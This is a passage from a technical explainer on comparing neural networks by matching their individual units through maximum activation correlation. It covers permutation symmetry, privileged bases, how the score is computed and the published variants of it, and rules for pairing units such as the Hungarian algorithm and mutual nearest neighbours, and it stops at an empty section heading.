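# Matching individual units across neural networks by maximum correlation

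## Why units in two networks have no common numbering

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by computing a long series of intermediate numbers. Anyone with access to the network can read these numbers, but nobody assigns them a meaning in advance. Their roles develop during training, which adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that multiply its internal signals. Two networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, often perform about equally well even though their weights look entirely different. Unit matching is one way to find out how different the networks really are. It involves running both on the same inputs, recording the intermediate numbers, and looking for pairs of units, one from each network, whose numbers rise and fall together. The approach dates to *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski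 and colleagues, 2015), which trained four image classifiers of one design from different random starts and searched each for counterparts of the others' units.

### Layers, units and activations

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the stage before and produces a new list. A unit, or neuron, is one entry of that new list, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. In a fully connected layer, the simplest kind, a unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Li and colleagues use "filters", "channels", "neurons" and "units" interchangeably.

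Many image networks use convolutional layers, in which a small set of weights slides across the picture and produces a value at each position. All the values from one set form a channel, which counts as one unit. A convolutional unit therefore has many activations per picture, while a unit in the fully connected layers higher up has only one. In the networks of Li and colleagues, the first layer has 96 channels on a 55 by 55 grid, so each of its 96 units has 3,025 activations per picture.

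Transformers, the design behind most current language models, need one more distinction. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token the network keeps a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this "residual stream" as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Two kinds of layer alternate along it. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers (for multi-layer perceptron) process each token on its own. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the MLP layer as

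$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{in}) + \mathbf{b}_{out}$$

Here **x** is the token's residual-stream vector after a normalising step, and σ is the activation function. The models that Gurnee and colleagues examined use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. An MLP unit is one entry of the list that σ produces, and it has one activation per token. One of these models, the medium-sized GPT-2, has 98,304 MLP units across its layers.

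Unlike an MLP unit, a residual-stream coordinate is one entry of the running total itself, and the network applies no activation function to it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has coordinates. Some papers call both "units", but the difference matters a good deal for matching, so a reader has to check which of the two a result concerns.

### Permutation symmetry

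Take a network with one input *x*, two hidden units and one output:

$$y = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(4-x)$$

Unit 1 has incoming weight 2, bias −1 and outgoing weight 3. Unit 2 has incoming weight −1, bias 4 and outgoing weight −1. For *x* = 2 the activations are 3 and 2, and the output is 9 − 2 = 7. If the two units are swapped along with all their weights, unit 1 has activation 2, unit 2 has activation 3, and the output is still −2 + 9 = 7. The swap leaves the output unchanged for every other *x* too, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter.

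For a hidden layer of any width, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the rule as

$$\sum_k \sigma(b_k + \mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{a}_k = \sum_k \sigma(b_{\pi(k)} + \mathbf{w}_{\pi(k)}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{a}_{\pi(k)}$$

where **w** holds a unit's incoming weights, *b* its bias, **a** its outgoing weights, and π is any reordering. Deeper networks have the same freedom at each hidden layer. As *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) explains, reordering the units and then applying the activation function gives the same list as doing it the other way round, so the next layer only has to reorder its incoming weights to match. Convolutional channels behave alike. Only the network's inputs and outputs keep a fixed order, since a given pixel or a given class label has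 a meaning from outside.

A layer of 96 channels thus has 96! orderings, roughly 10 to the power of 150, and all of them compute the same function. The usual random initialisation does not favour one over another either, since it treats the positions in a layer alike. If unit 17 of one network detects diagonal edges, its counterpart in a separately trained network may sit at position 60. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, describe such networks as having no shared "neuron-index reference frame", and a comparison of unit 17 with unit 17 is then a comparison of two units picked more or less at random. (A fine-tuned copy of a network is a different case, because it starts out with the original's numbering.)

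The symmetry argument shows that unit numbers carry no information across networks, but it doesn't guarantee that a unit in one network has a counterpart in another. Experiments are needed to find out whether some renumbering would align two trained networks.

### Pearson correlation

ReLU networks have a second freedom. Multiply unit 1's incoming weight and bias by ten, divide its outgoing weight by ten, and the example becomes

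$$y = 0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(20x-10) - \mathrm{ReLU}(4-x)$$

The output is the same for every *x*, but unit 1's activations are ten times as large. Comparing raw activations would show a big difference between two units that do the same job. Li and colleagues chose correlation because it does not depend on the scale of the activations.

The Pearson correlation between two units asks whether they tend to be above and below their own averages on the same inputs. For each input, take the distance of the first unit's activation from that unit's mean, do the same for the second unit, and multiply the two. Average these products over all inputs, then divide by the two standard deviations, which measure how widely each unit's activations spread. For unit *i* in one network and unit *j* in the other, with activations *X* and *Y*:

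$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(X_i-\mu_i)(Y_j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Here μ is a mean, σ with a subscript is a standard deviation (not the activation function above), and 𝔼 is the average over inputs. The correlation lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when one unit's activations are an exact increasing linear function of the other's, −1 when they are an exact decreasing one, and 0 when there is no linear relation.

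Suppose one unit produces 0, 1, 2 and 5 on four inputs, and the other produces 3, 23, 43 and 103. The second list is twenty times the first, plus three, and the correlation is exactly 1. Subtracting the mean removes the three. The factor of twenty multiplies both the numerator and the standard deviation in the denominator, so it cancels. Ignoring the offset is as reasonable as ignoring the scale, since the next layer can absorb a constant shift into its biases.

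### Rotation and the privileged basis

Unlike permutation and scaling, rotation mixes units together. If a layer has *n* units, its activations for each input are the coordinates of a point in *n*-dimensional space, with one axis per unit. A rotation turns the axes and keeps all distances between points the same. For two units *h*₁ and *h*₂, a 45-degree rotation gives the new coordinates (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2 and (*h*₂ − *h*₁)/√2, each of which combines both original units.

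When the next step is purely linear, multiplying the activations by a rotation matrix and the next weights by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. There is then no reason to prefer the original axes to any rotated set. There would be little reason to expect one network's coordinates to resemble another's one by one, even if both held exactly the same information.

An elementwise nonlinearity, one that acts on each number separately, removes this freedom. For example, two inputs might give a pair of ReLU units the values (1, −1) and (2, −2) before the ReLU. The ReLU turns these into (1, 0) and (2, 0), which later layers can tell apart. If the two points are first rotated clockwise by 45 degrees, they become (0, −1.41) and (0, −2.83). ReLU then sends both to (0, 0), and no later weights can separate them. The unit axes of such a layer are therefore special, and *Toy Models of Superposition*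 (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls them a privileged basis.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, identified the invertible matrices *A* that a later matrix *B* can compensate for, meaning that σ(*A***x**) = *B*σ(**x**) for every **x**. With no activation function, every invertible *A* qualifies. With the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, only permutations do. With ReLU, only permutations combined with positive rescaling qualify. For GELU, according to *Relative Representations* (2024), each such matrix is a permutation times a diagonal matrix, which rules out rotations that mix units. Unit matching handles permutations by searching over pairs of units, and positive rescaling doesn't change their correlation.

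Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They transformed the signals just before one of its activation functions, froze the network up to that point, and trained the rest for another 50 epochs (passes through the data). The later layers recovered far more of the lost accuracy after a random permutation and rescaling than after a random rotation. In a second experiment, they counted how many units in a ResNet-50 image classifier matched a human-labelled visual concept. The count fell as they rotated the axes away from the units. It did not fall in a version without the ReLU at that point, but that version started with far fewer such units, so the count had less room to fall.

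On this reasoning, MLP units and convolutional channels have privileged axes, and the residual stream should not. Every layer connects to the stream through a linear map, so one can rotate the stream together with all the matrices attached to it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a trained 200-million-parameter model, after replacing its normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike, and the loss barely changed. Yet the coordinates of their models were not interchangeable, because 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. With randomly chosen axes, these values would have been spread across more coordinates. They provisionally attributed this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales the update of each weight separately. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer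 causes privileged basis in transformer*, found that models they trained with plain stochastic gradient descent had no privileged residual basis, which supports this explanation.

Matching units across networks depends on special axes in one network recurring in another, which they may not do. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 language models by pairing each residual coordinate of one model with its most correlated coordinate in another, then measuring the correlation on held-out sentences. The average was 0.27, against 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop appeared in all 12 pairs of models, so it is probably real, but it is tiny, and the best rotation found gave much higher correlations than the original axes. Residual coordinates are therefore a poor place to look for one-to-one counterparts.

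Theory gives some reason to hope that individual units will match across networks in layers with an elementwise nonlinearity. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if two sufficiently minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task, and adjacent layers agree up to a linear map, then their single-unit axes must also agree. Networks in practical use are rarely minimal, so the theorem explains why matches might occur but does not predict how many.

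### Polysemantic units and superposition

A privileged basis makes features (properties of the input that a network represents) more likely to align with units, but does not guarantee that they will. Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues consider such units especially common in large language models.

One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space. In one toy model, five features share two dimensions, and their directions point to the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, but this does little harm if the features are rarely active at the same time. Two networks that store the same features this way may still divide them differently among their units, leaving no unit with a close match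 in the other network even though both networks contain the same information.

### Same inputs, or same effect?

Matching by correlation tests whether two units respond to the same inputs, but not whether they have the same effect on the rest of the network. In an MLP, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, a unit's row of *W*<sub>in</sub> determines which inputs activate it, and its outgoing weights in *W*<sub>out</sub> determine what it does downstream.

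Changing the outgoing weight of unit 1 in the two-unit network from 3 to −3 leaves its activation on every input the same, so its correlation with the original unit 1 is exactly 1. But at *x* = 2, it now subtracts 9 from the output instead of adding 9. Units can also have the same effect on the output without being strongly correlated. Gurnee and colleagues describe a unit that lowers the probability of the numbers 1700 to 2050, mostly years, as the next token. Two units could both do that in different contexts and show hardly any correlation.

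A high correlation between two units is still evidence about the computations that lead to them. A unit's activation is the result of those computations, so if two units agree across a wide range of inputs, the computations before them produce nearly the same result, even if the steps differ. Finding out how each network uses that result requires looking at the unit's outgoing weights or intervening, for instance by ablation, which means setting the unit's activation to zero or some other fixed value and seeing what the network does worse.

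## Computing the maximum-correlation score

For each unit in network A, the maximum-correlation score is the highest Pearson correlation between that unit's activations and those of any candidate unit in network B. The score depends on which inputs are used, which activations are recorded, and how they are paired when the two networks divide an image or a sentence differently.

### Choosing inputs and recording activations

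Both networks have to run on the same inputs, because correlation compares their units input by input. Li and colleagues ran their classifiers on the whole ImageNet validation set, 50,000 pictures that the networks had not trained on. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to five small GPT-2 models, using 5 million tokens.

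The networks' outputs don't have to be comparable. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, compared 18 networks, of which 15 translate English into one of five languages and three reproduce the English. All 18 can take the same English sentences as input. An image generator has no input picture, since it starts from random numbers. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which looks for units shared by image classifiers and generators, therefore records the generator's units while it produces a picture and then gives that picture to the classifier. It used 1,600 generated pictures.

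A correlation describes how two units relate only on the sampled inputs. A unit that responds to French will barely vary on English text, and the little variation it shows may be noise. If it doesn't vary at all, its standard deviation is zero and the correlation is undefined, so one has to drop the unit or give it a score of zero by convention. Layer averages seem less sensitive to the choice of text. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, compared language models on the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English sentences, and got very similar results on text from the web, though individual units could still have had different best matches on the two datasets.

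The correlation between two units can depend on whether their values are recorded before or after the activation function. Suppose two ReLU units have the values (−1, 1, −3, 3) and (−3, 1, −1, 3) before the ReLU. Their correlation is 0.8. After the ReLU, both become (0, 1, 0, 3), and the correlation is 1. Later layers receive only the values after the ReLU, which are identical for the two units on these inputs. *Rosetta Neurons* uses the values after the activation function, on the grounds that they give more distinct activation maps.

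### Lining up positions

The two lists of activations must have the same length, and corresponding entries must come from the same place in the same input. Networks with the same architecture need no extra alignment. In the networks of Li and colleagues, for example, each position in a channel corresponds to the same position in the other network's channels at that layer. With 50,000 pictures, each first-layer channel has about 151 million values.

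Image networks of different designs often have maps of different sizes. *Rosetta Neurons* stretches the smaller map to the size of the larger one by bilinear interpolation, which fills each new position with a weighted average of the four nearest old values. A position halfway between neighbouring values of 0 and 4, for example, gets a 2. *Rosetta Neurons* then calculates means, variances and correlations over all pictures and positions together, so two units score well only if they respond at the same places in the same pictures.

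Interpolation can't restore detail that the coarse map lacks. Stretching a 7 by 7 map to 14 by 14 gives 196 values per picture, but they all come from 49 measurements. A coarse unit and a fine unit that detect the same small object may correlate imperfectly just because the coarse response is blurred.

Token positions in text line up when two models use the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues compared with one another share a tokeniser. Wu and colleagues compared models that do not all split words the same way, including BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, so they used whole words instead of tokens. When a model split a word into pieces, they kept only the activation at the last piece. For example, if one model splits "unhappiness" into "un", "happi" and "ness", and another splits it into "unhappi" and "ness", they keep one value from each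 model, the activation at "ness".

In a model that reads from left to right, a unit's activation can depend on the whole word only at the last piece. But the method discards activations at the earlier pieces, so a unit that fires only on "un" would appear inactive on "unhappiness". Bau and colleagues didn't face this problem because their networks took one vector per word as input, built from the word's characters.

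### From activations to a score

Once the lists line up, standardise each unit by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Put the results for network A in a matrix *Z*<sub>A</sub>, with one row per input position and one column per unit, and do the same for network B. With *n* positions, the correlation matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\,Z_A^{\top} Z_B$$

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the correlation matrix is the correlation between unit *i* of A and unit *j* of B. The largest entry in row *i* is unit *i*'s maximum-correlation score, and the column of that entry identifies the matching unit in B.

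Suppose unit *a* in network A has activations (0, 1, 0, 3) on four inputs. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1.22, so its standardised values are (−0.82, 0, −0.82, 1.63). Network B has three candidates:

| Candidate | Activations | Standardised | Correlation with *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b*₁ | (1, 3, 1, 7) | (−0.82, 0, −0.82, 1.63) | 1 |
| *b*₂ | (3, 2, 3, 0) | (0.82, 0, 0.82, −1.63) | −1 |
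| *b*₃ | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (−0.58, 1.73, −0.58, −0.58) | 0 |

The best match is *b*₁, which equals 2*a* + 1, and the score is 1. Candidate *b*₂ equals 3 − *a*, so it is lowest where *a* is highest.

Candidate *b*₃ has a correlation of zero even though both it and *a* fire on the second input. That input contributes nothing to the correlation because *a*'s activation there is exactly its average. On the other three inputs, *b*₃ is silent and *a*'s deviations from its average cancel out, since *a* is below average on two and far above on one. Firing together on some inputs therefore does not guarantee a positive correlation, and the inputs with the largest activations affect the correlation most.

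The score for a whole layer is the average of the row maxima over its units. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, lists this kind of average as "Correlation Match". Like the individual correlations, the score doesn't change if a unit's activations are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive number. It also doesn't depend on the order of the units.

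The average depends on the direction of the comparison. In the example, *a* is the only unit in its network, so the average from A to B is 1. From B to A, each of the three candidates can only be matched with *a*, so their scores are 1, −1 and 0, and the average is 0. Very different layers can also have the same average. A value of 0.5 could mean that every unit has a mediocre match, or that half have perfect matches and the rest have none.

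### Running sums

Storing all the activations quickly becomes impractical. The 98,304 MLP units of GPT-2 medium produce 9.8 trillion activations on 100 million tokens, which take up about 39 terabytes at four bytes each.

There is no need to keep them, because the correlation depends only on a few sums. For units *i* and *j* with activations *x* and *y*:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{n\sum xy - \sum x \sum y}{\sqrt{n\sum x^2 - (\sum x)^2}\;\sqrt{n\sum y^2 - (\sum y)^2}}$$

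A program can run both networks on a batch of text, add the batch's contribution to each sum, and delete the activations before the next batch. For *a* and *b*₁, with two inputs per batch, the first batch adds 3 to the sum of products and the second adds 21, for a total of 24. The activations sum to 4 and 12, and their squares sum to 10 and 60. The numerator is 4 × 24 − 4 × 12 = 48, the denominator is √24 × √96 = 48, and the correlation is again 1.

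Nearly all the memory goes to storing a matrix of sums of products, with one entry for each pair of units. Two networks of 98,304 units each have about 9.66 billion pairs, which take roughly 39 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, regardless of the number of tokens. The matrix can also be computed in blocks, one for each pair of layers. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 4,096 MLP units, so comparing two such networks involves 576 blocks, each with 16.8 million entries that take 67 megabytes. Computing one block at a time saves memory but requires running the networks on the same text repeatedly. Either way, the calculation needs almost 10^18 multiplications for 100 million tokens.

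Rounding errors can spoil this formula when a unit's mean is much larger than its standard deviation. With a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 1, the average square is 1,000,001 and the squared mean is 1,000,000. Single-precision numbers hold about seven digits, so their computed difference is mostly rounding error. Subtracting a rough estimate of the unit's mean from each of its activations beforehand avoids this without changing the correlation. Computing the sums in higher precision also helps.

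### The published definitions

Papers that use a maximum correlation differ in which candidates they search and how they combine the results. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the score of unit *i* in layer *l* of network *n*, compared with network *m*, is

$$\max_{j}\; \rho\big(X^{(n)}_{l,i},\, X^{(m)}_{l,j}\big)$$

Each unit is compared only with units in the same layer *l* of the other network, so a first-layer unit has 96 candidates.

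Bau and colleagues wanted to rank units by importance, on the hypothesis that separately trained translation networks develop similar important units. They had many networks to compare at once, which led them to two scores. For unit *i* of model *m*, they define

$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(x^m_i) = \max_{j,\;m'\neq m} \big|\rho(x^m_i, x^{m'}_j)\big|$$

$$\mathrm{MinCorr}(x^m_i) = \min_{m'\neq m}\; \max_{j}\; \big|\rho(x^m_i, x^{m'}_j)\big|$$

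MaxCorr scores a unit by its best match in any other network, so one good counterpart is enough for a high score. MinCorr takes the unit's best match in each other network and uses the weakest of these matches as the score, so a high score requires a good counterpart in every network. Both scores consider only candidates from the top layer of the encoder, the part of the network that reads the source sentence.

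A unit's MaxCorr and MinCorr can differ widely. For example, one unit in an English-to-Arabic network separates present-tense from past-tense verbs. Its best match in the other 17 networks is in an English-to-French network, which gives it a MaxCorr of 0.69. Its MinCorr is 0.03, which comes from one of the three networks that only reproduce English. Without those three, its MinCorr would be 0.18. The unit's highest absolute correlation in each of the 17 networks averages 0.40. MinCorr therefore depends heavily on the choice of comparison networks, because one unsuitable network can give a low score to a unit that has good matches elsewhere.

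For each unit, Gurnee and colleagues find the maximum signed correlation with any MLP unit in each of four other networks, then average the four maxima. They subtract a baseline from this average to get the excess correlation. Nandan and colleagues search the same way but keep a separate score for each of the four other networks.

Wu and colleagues wanted to compare layers. Their measure, neuronsim, scores unit *k* in layer *l* of model *m* against one chosen layer *l′* of model *m′*:

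$$\mathrm{neuronsim}\big(h^{(m)}_l[k],\, h^{(m')}_{l'}\big) = \max_{k'} \big|\rho\big(h^{(m')}_{l'}[k'],\, h^{(m)}_l[k]\big)\big|$$

It then averages over the *N*<sub>m</sub> units in layer *l*:

$$\mathrm{neuronsim}\big(h^{(m)}_l,\, h^{(m')}_{l'}\big) = \frac{1}{N_m}\sum_k \mathrm{neuronsim}\big(h^{(m)}_l[k],\, h^{(m')}_{l'}\big)$$

Repeating this for every pair of layers gives a grid of layer similarities. The two layers may belong to the same model, but comparing a layer with itself always gives a score of 1 because each unit correlates perfectly with itself.

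| Score | Candidates for one unit | Correlation | How the maxima combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Same layer of one other network | Signed | One score per unit, also averaged by layer |
| MaxCorr, Bau and colleagues | Top encoder layer of every other network | Absolute | Highest over networks |
| MinCorr, Bau and colleagues | Top encoder layer of every other network | Absolute | Lowest over networks |
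| neuronsim, Wu and colleagues | One chosen layer, in the same or another network | Absolute | Average over the layer's units |
| Gurnee and colleagues | All MLP layers of another network | Signed | Average over four networks |
| Nandan and colleagues | All MLP layers of another network | Signed | Separate for each network |
| *Rosetta Neurons* | All layers of another network | Signed | Separate for each pair of networks |

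If the search covers only the same layer, a unit with a low score may still have a close match one layer up. If it covers the whole network, a low score rules out a close match at any depth, at least on the sampled inputs. A high score from a whole-network search doesn't show that the two units sit at similar depths, so one has to look up the partner's layer separately.

Adding candidates can raise the maximum correlation but never lower it. A unit with 98,304 candidates has far more chances of a good match, including a lucky one, than a unit with 96. Scores from searches of different sizes therefore cannot be compared without a baseline for chance matches.

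### Signed or absolute correlation

*b*₂ has a correlation of −1 with *a*, so it ties with *b*₁ as a perfect match if we use absolute values, but is the worst of the three candidates if we use signed values. Klabunde and colleagues give a sign change as an example of a difference that one may choose to ignore, and stress that the right choice depends on the context. For unit matching, a good guide is whether a network could flip the unit's sign and compensate elsewhere.

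The translation networks of Bau and colleagues are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sentence word by word and update a stored value for each unit. The unit's activation is tanh of this value, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. Since tanh(−*x*) = −tanh(*x*), reversing the sign of the weights that supply new content to the unit, and of all the weights that read from it, reverses the sign of its activation without changing the network's output, so training favors neither sign.

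A search that took the sign of the correlation into account would have missed many of the tense unit's best matches in the 17 other networks. Twelve of these matches correlate negatively with it, including all those in the networks that translate into French, Russian and Chinese. In the translation networks, every match ranks among the top five units for predicting verb tense, whatever the sign of its correlation.

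ReLU units have no such symmetry, since ReLU(−*x*) is not −ReLU(*x*). If *a* is a ReLU unit that responds to dogs, *b*₂ is active on everything except dogs. The next layer can still recover *a* from *b*₂ with a weight of −1 and a bias of 3, so the two hold the same information. But ablating them has different effects. Setting *a* to zero removes the evidence for a dog, while setting *b*₂ to zero affects the next layer as a strong dog signal would, on every input. GELU also lacks the symmetry, although it dips slightly below zero for some negative inputs. Signed correlation is the better default for ReLU and GELU units if the aim is to find units that do the same job.

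For units that are rarely active, the choice makes little difference. ReLU activations are never negative, so the correlation between two such units is lowest when they never fire together, and even then it is close to zero. For example, two units that each fire at a fixed strength on 1% of inputs, never on the same ones, have a correlation of about −0.01. A strongly negative correlation requires at least one unit to be active on a large share of inputs.

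Wu and colleagues compare the word vectors that each layer outputs, which in a transformer are residual-stream coordinates. No activation function acts on these, so flipping a coordinate's sign is mostly harmless, and absolute correlation makes more sense than signed correlation.

### Mutual information and activation regions

Pearson correlation only measures linear relationships. To check whether this distorted their matches, Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces the uncertainty about the other's:

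$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

In the four-input example, the mutual information between *a* and each of *b*₁ and *b*₂ is 1.5 bits, because either candidate's activation determines *a*'s exactly. Mutual information therefore ignores a sign flip, as absolute correlation does. The mutual information between *a* and *b*₃ is 0.81 bits even though their correlation is zero, because *b*₃ fires only when *a* equals 1, which is a nonlinear relationship.

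Activations are continuous, so Li and colleagues estimated the probabilities by sorting 60,000 randomly sampled activations into bins. Each bin held 5% of a unit's values, and an additional bin held values at or near zero, which are common in ReLU units. Seven of the eight best matches in the first layer were the same as with correlation, and the researchers describe the overall results as qualitatively the same. Plots of the paired activations for several example units also showed simple relationships. Li and colleagues concluded that correlation, which is faster to compute, was adequate.

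This is reassuring for the strongest matches, but they are also the easiest test, because two units with a nearly perfect linear relationship will score highly on both measures. The methods are more likely to disagree about units with moderate scores, which the count of seven out of eight doesn't include.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, proposes comparing units by their activation regions and ignoring the size of their activations. A ReLU unit's activation region is the set of inputs on which it fires. Multiplying the unit's output by a positive constant doesn't change this region. In practice, one runs the network on a sample of inputs and records the unit's signature, which has a 1 for each input on which the unit fires and a 0 for the rest. The distance between two signatures is the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of inputs on which exactly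 one unit fires, among those on which at least one does.

Long signatures are slow to compare, so the method compresses them with MinHash. It puts the inputs in a random order and records the first one on which each unit fires. The chance that two units have the same first input equals their Jaccard similarity (1 minus the distance), so the fraction of many random orders in which they agree estimates that similarity. The method then uses these estimates to find an optimal pairwise matching.

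Comparing activation regions can rank candidates very differently from correlation. In the example, *a* fires on inputs 2 and 4, *b*₁ on all four, *b*₂ on the first three and *b*₃ on the second only. Their Jaccard similarities with *a* are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, so *b*₃ ties with *b*₁, even though *b*₁ is an exact linear function of *a*. Comparing signatures can reveal shared firing that correlation misses, but it can't distinguish a unit that fires on half of all pictures, strongly for dogs and weakly otherwise, from one that fires equally on the same half.

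## Choosing the rule that pairs the units

A correlation matrix doesn't settle which units count as partners. Taking the largest entry in each row, as the maximum-correlation score does, is one rule among several, and the rules can disagree even about units with very high correlations. Suppose networks A and B have three units each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
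| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

### Semi-matching

Semi-matching pairs each unit in A with the unit in B it correlates with most, even if other units in A have the same partner. A1 and A2 both pair with B1, A3 pairs with B2, and B3 has no partner. The three correlations are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40, which average 0.72.

The average depends on the direction here too. From B to A, B1's best match is A1 at 0.90, and the best match for both B2 and B3 is A3, at 0.40 and 0.35, so the average is only 0.55. This average is lower because two of the three units in B have no close counterpart in A, while the average from A to B is higher because two units in A resemble B1.

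### One-to-one matching

One-to-one matching uses each unit once and looks for the pairing with the highest total correlation. For two layers of *N* units, the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_{i,\pi(i)}$$

where π is a reordering of B's units. Of the six possible pairings in the example, the best is A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, with a total of 1.55 and an average of 0.52. The average is the same in both directions. It can't exceed either semi-matching average, since no unit can do better than its own best candidate.

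A2's correlation drops from 0.85 to 0.30 because B1 is paired with A1. A3's correlation also drops slightly. Its best match is B2, but pairing them would leave A2 with B3, at a correlation of 0.05, and lower the total to 1.35. A3 is therefore paired with B3, at 0.35. A one-to-one matching can thus include a pair that helps the total but is not the best match for either unit, such as A2–B2.

Trying every pairing is impractical for real layers, since even a 96-channel layer has 96! of them. Li and colleagues cite the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm for this step, but *The Hopcroft-Karp Algorithm*, from Dalhousie University, explains that it finds a maximum-cardinality matching, meaning as many pairs as possible from a list of permitted ones. It ignores how good each pair is. If every pair in the example is permitted, all six pairings contain three pairs, so Hopcroft–Karp could return any of them, including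 A1–B2, A2–B3 and A3–B1, whose total is 0.40. Anyone repeating the work therefore needs another algorithm, though the citation doesn't by itself cast doubt on the results of Li and colleagues, because the objective they describe is the weighted one.

The Hungarian algorithm is the usual choice for the weighted problem, also known as the assignment problem. It gives every unit a numeric label so that the labels of any two units from different networks add up to at least the units' correlation. It then adjusts the labels until it can pair all the units using only pairs whose labels add up to exactly the units' correlation. According to Brilliant's *Matching Algorithms (Graph Theory)*, such a pairing must have the maximum total correlation.

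We can see why in the example by giving A1, A2 and A3 the labels 0.30, 0.25 and 0.35, and B1, B2 and B3 the labels 0.60, 0.05 and 0. No correlation in the matrix exceeds the sum of its two labels. Any one-to-one pairing uses each label once, so its total correlation can't exceed the sum of all six labels, which is 1.55. The pairing A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3 has a total of 1.55, so no pairing has a higher total.

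Mayr and Räcke's lecture notes, *The Hopcroft-Karp Algorithm*, also cover weighted matching and give a running time of order *n*³ for a careful implementation. Doubling the width of both layers therefore makes the calculation take about eight times as long.

### Duplicates

A2 has a very close counterpart in B1, but the one-to-one rule pairs B1 with A1, which resembles it slightly more. The one-to-one result alone therefore makes A2 look as if it has no good counterpart in B. If the correlation between A1 and B1 were 0.70 instead of 0.90, the rule would pair A2 with B1, and A1 would look like the unit without a match.

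A1 and A2 correlate with the same unit at 0.90 and 0.85, so their correlation with each other must be at least 0.53. When a unit has a low one-to-one correlation, it is worth checking its row in the matrix to see whether a good partner was matched to another unit, and the correlations within network A to see whether that other unit is a near-duplicate.

Li and colleagues found that the two rules gave most first-layer units the same partner, especially units with high correlations. Where the rules disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much weaker match. They suggest that the networks may use different numbers of units to span the same subspace (set of directions) in activation space. For example, one network might represent human faces with six units and the other with five. One-to-one matching can then pair five of the six with face units, but it pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated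 unit.

The compared networks have equally wide layers, so an extra face unit in one means that the other has a spare unit for something else. One-to-one matching has to use both, even if they have nothing in common. This explanation is plausible, but the gap between the two rules doesn't establish it, because the gap looks the same whether a unit loses its partner to a near-duplicate or to a rather different unit that happens to correlate with the same candidate.

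### Mutual nearest neighbours

Another option is to leave doubtful units out by pairing only mutual nearest neighbours, units that are each other's most correlated candidates. In the example, these are A1–B1 and A3–B2. A2 has no partner because its best candidate, B1, correlates more strongly with A1. B3 has none either, because its best candidate, A3, correlates more strongly with B2.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, use this rule to find MLP units that recur across models, because it removes one-sided and noisy matches. When several comparisons share a model, they keep only the units of that model that have a partner in every comparison. They also define a looser version, which pairs two units if each is among the other's *k* best candidates. With *k* = 2, the example has five pairs, including A2–B1, the 0.85 match that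 the strict rule rejects, but also A2–B2, at only 0.30.

Mutual agreement does not measure the strength of a match. The strict rule accepts A3–B2 at 0.40 and rejects A2–B1 at 0.85. It also always finds at least one pair, even between unrelated networks, because the largest entry in a matrix is the largest in its row and column. A count of mutual nearest neighbours therefore needs a minimum correlation or a comparison with chance.

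This rule leaves out duplicate units that semi-matching would pair. If network A had ten nearly identical units that all resembled B1, at most one would be paired. Dividing the number of pairs by the number of units in A would then understate the share of A's units that have a counterpart in B. But if the goal is a list of separate correspondences, a single pair for all ten units may be the right result.

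### Soft matching

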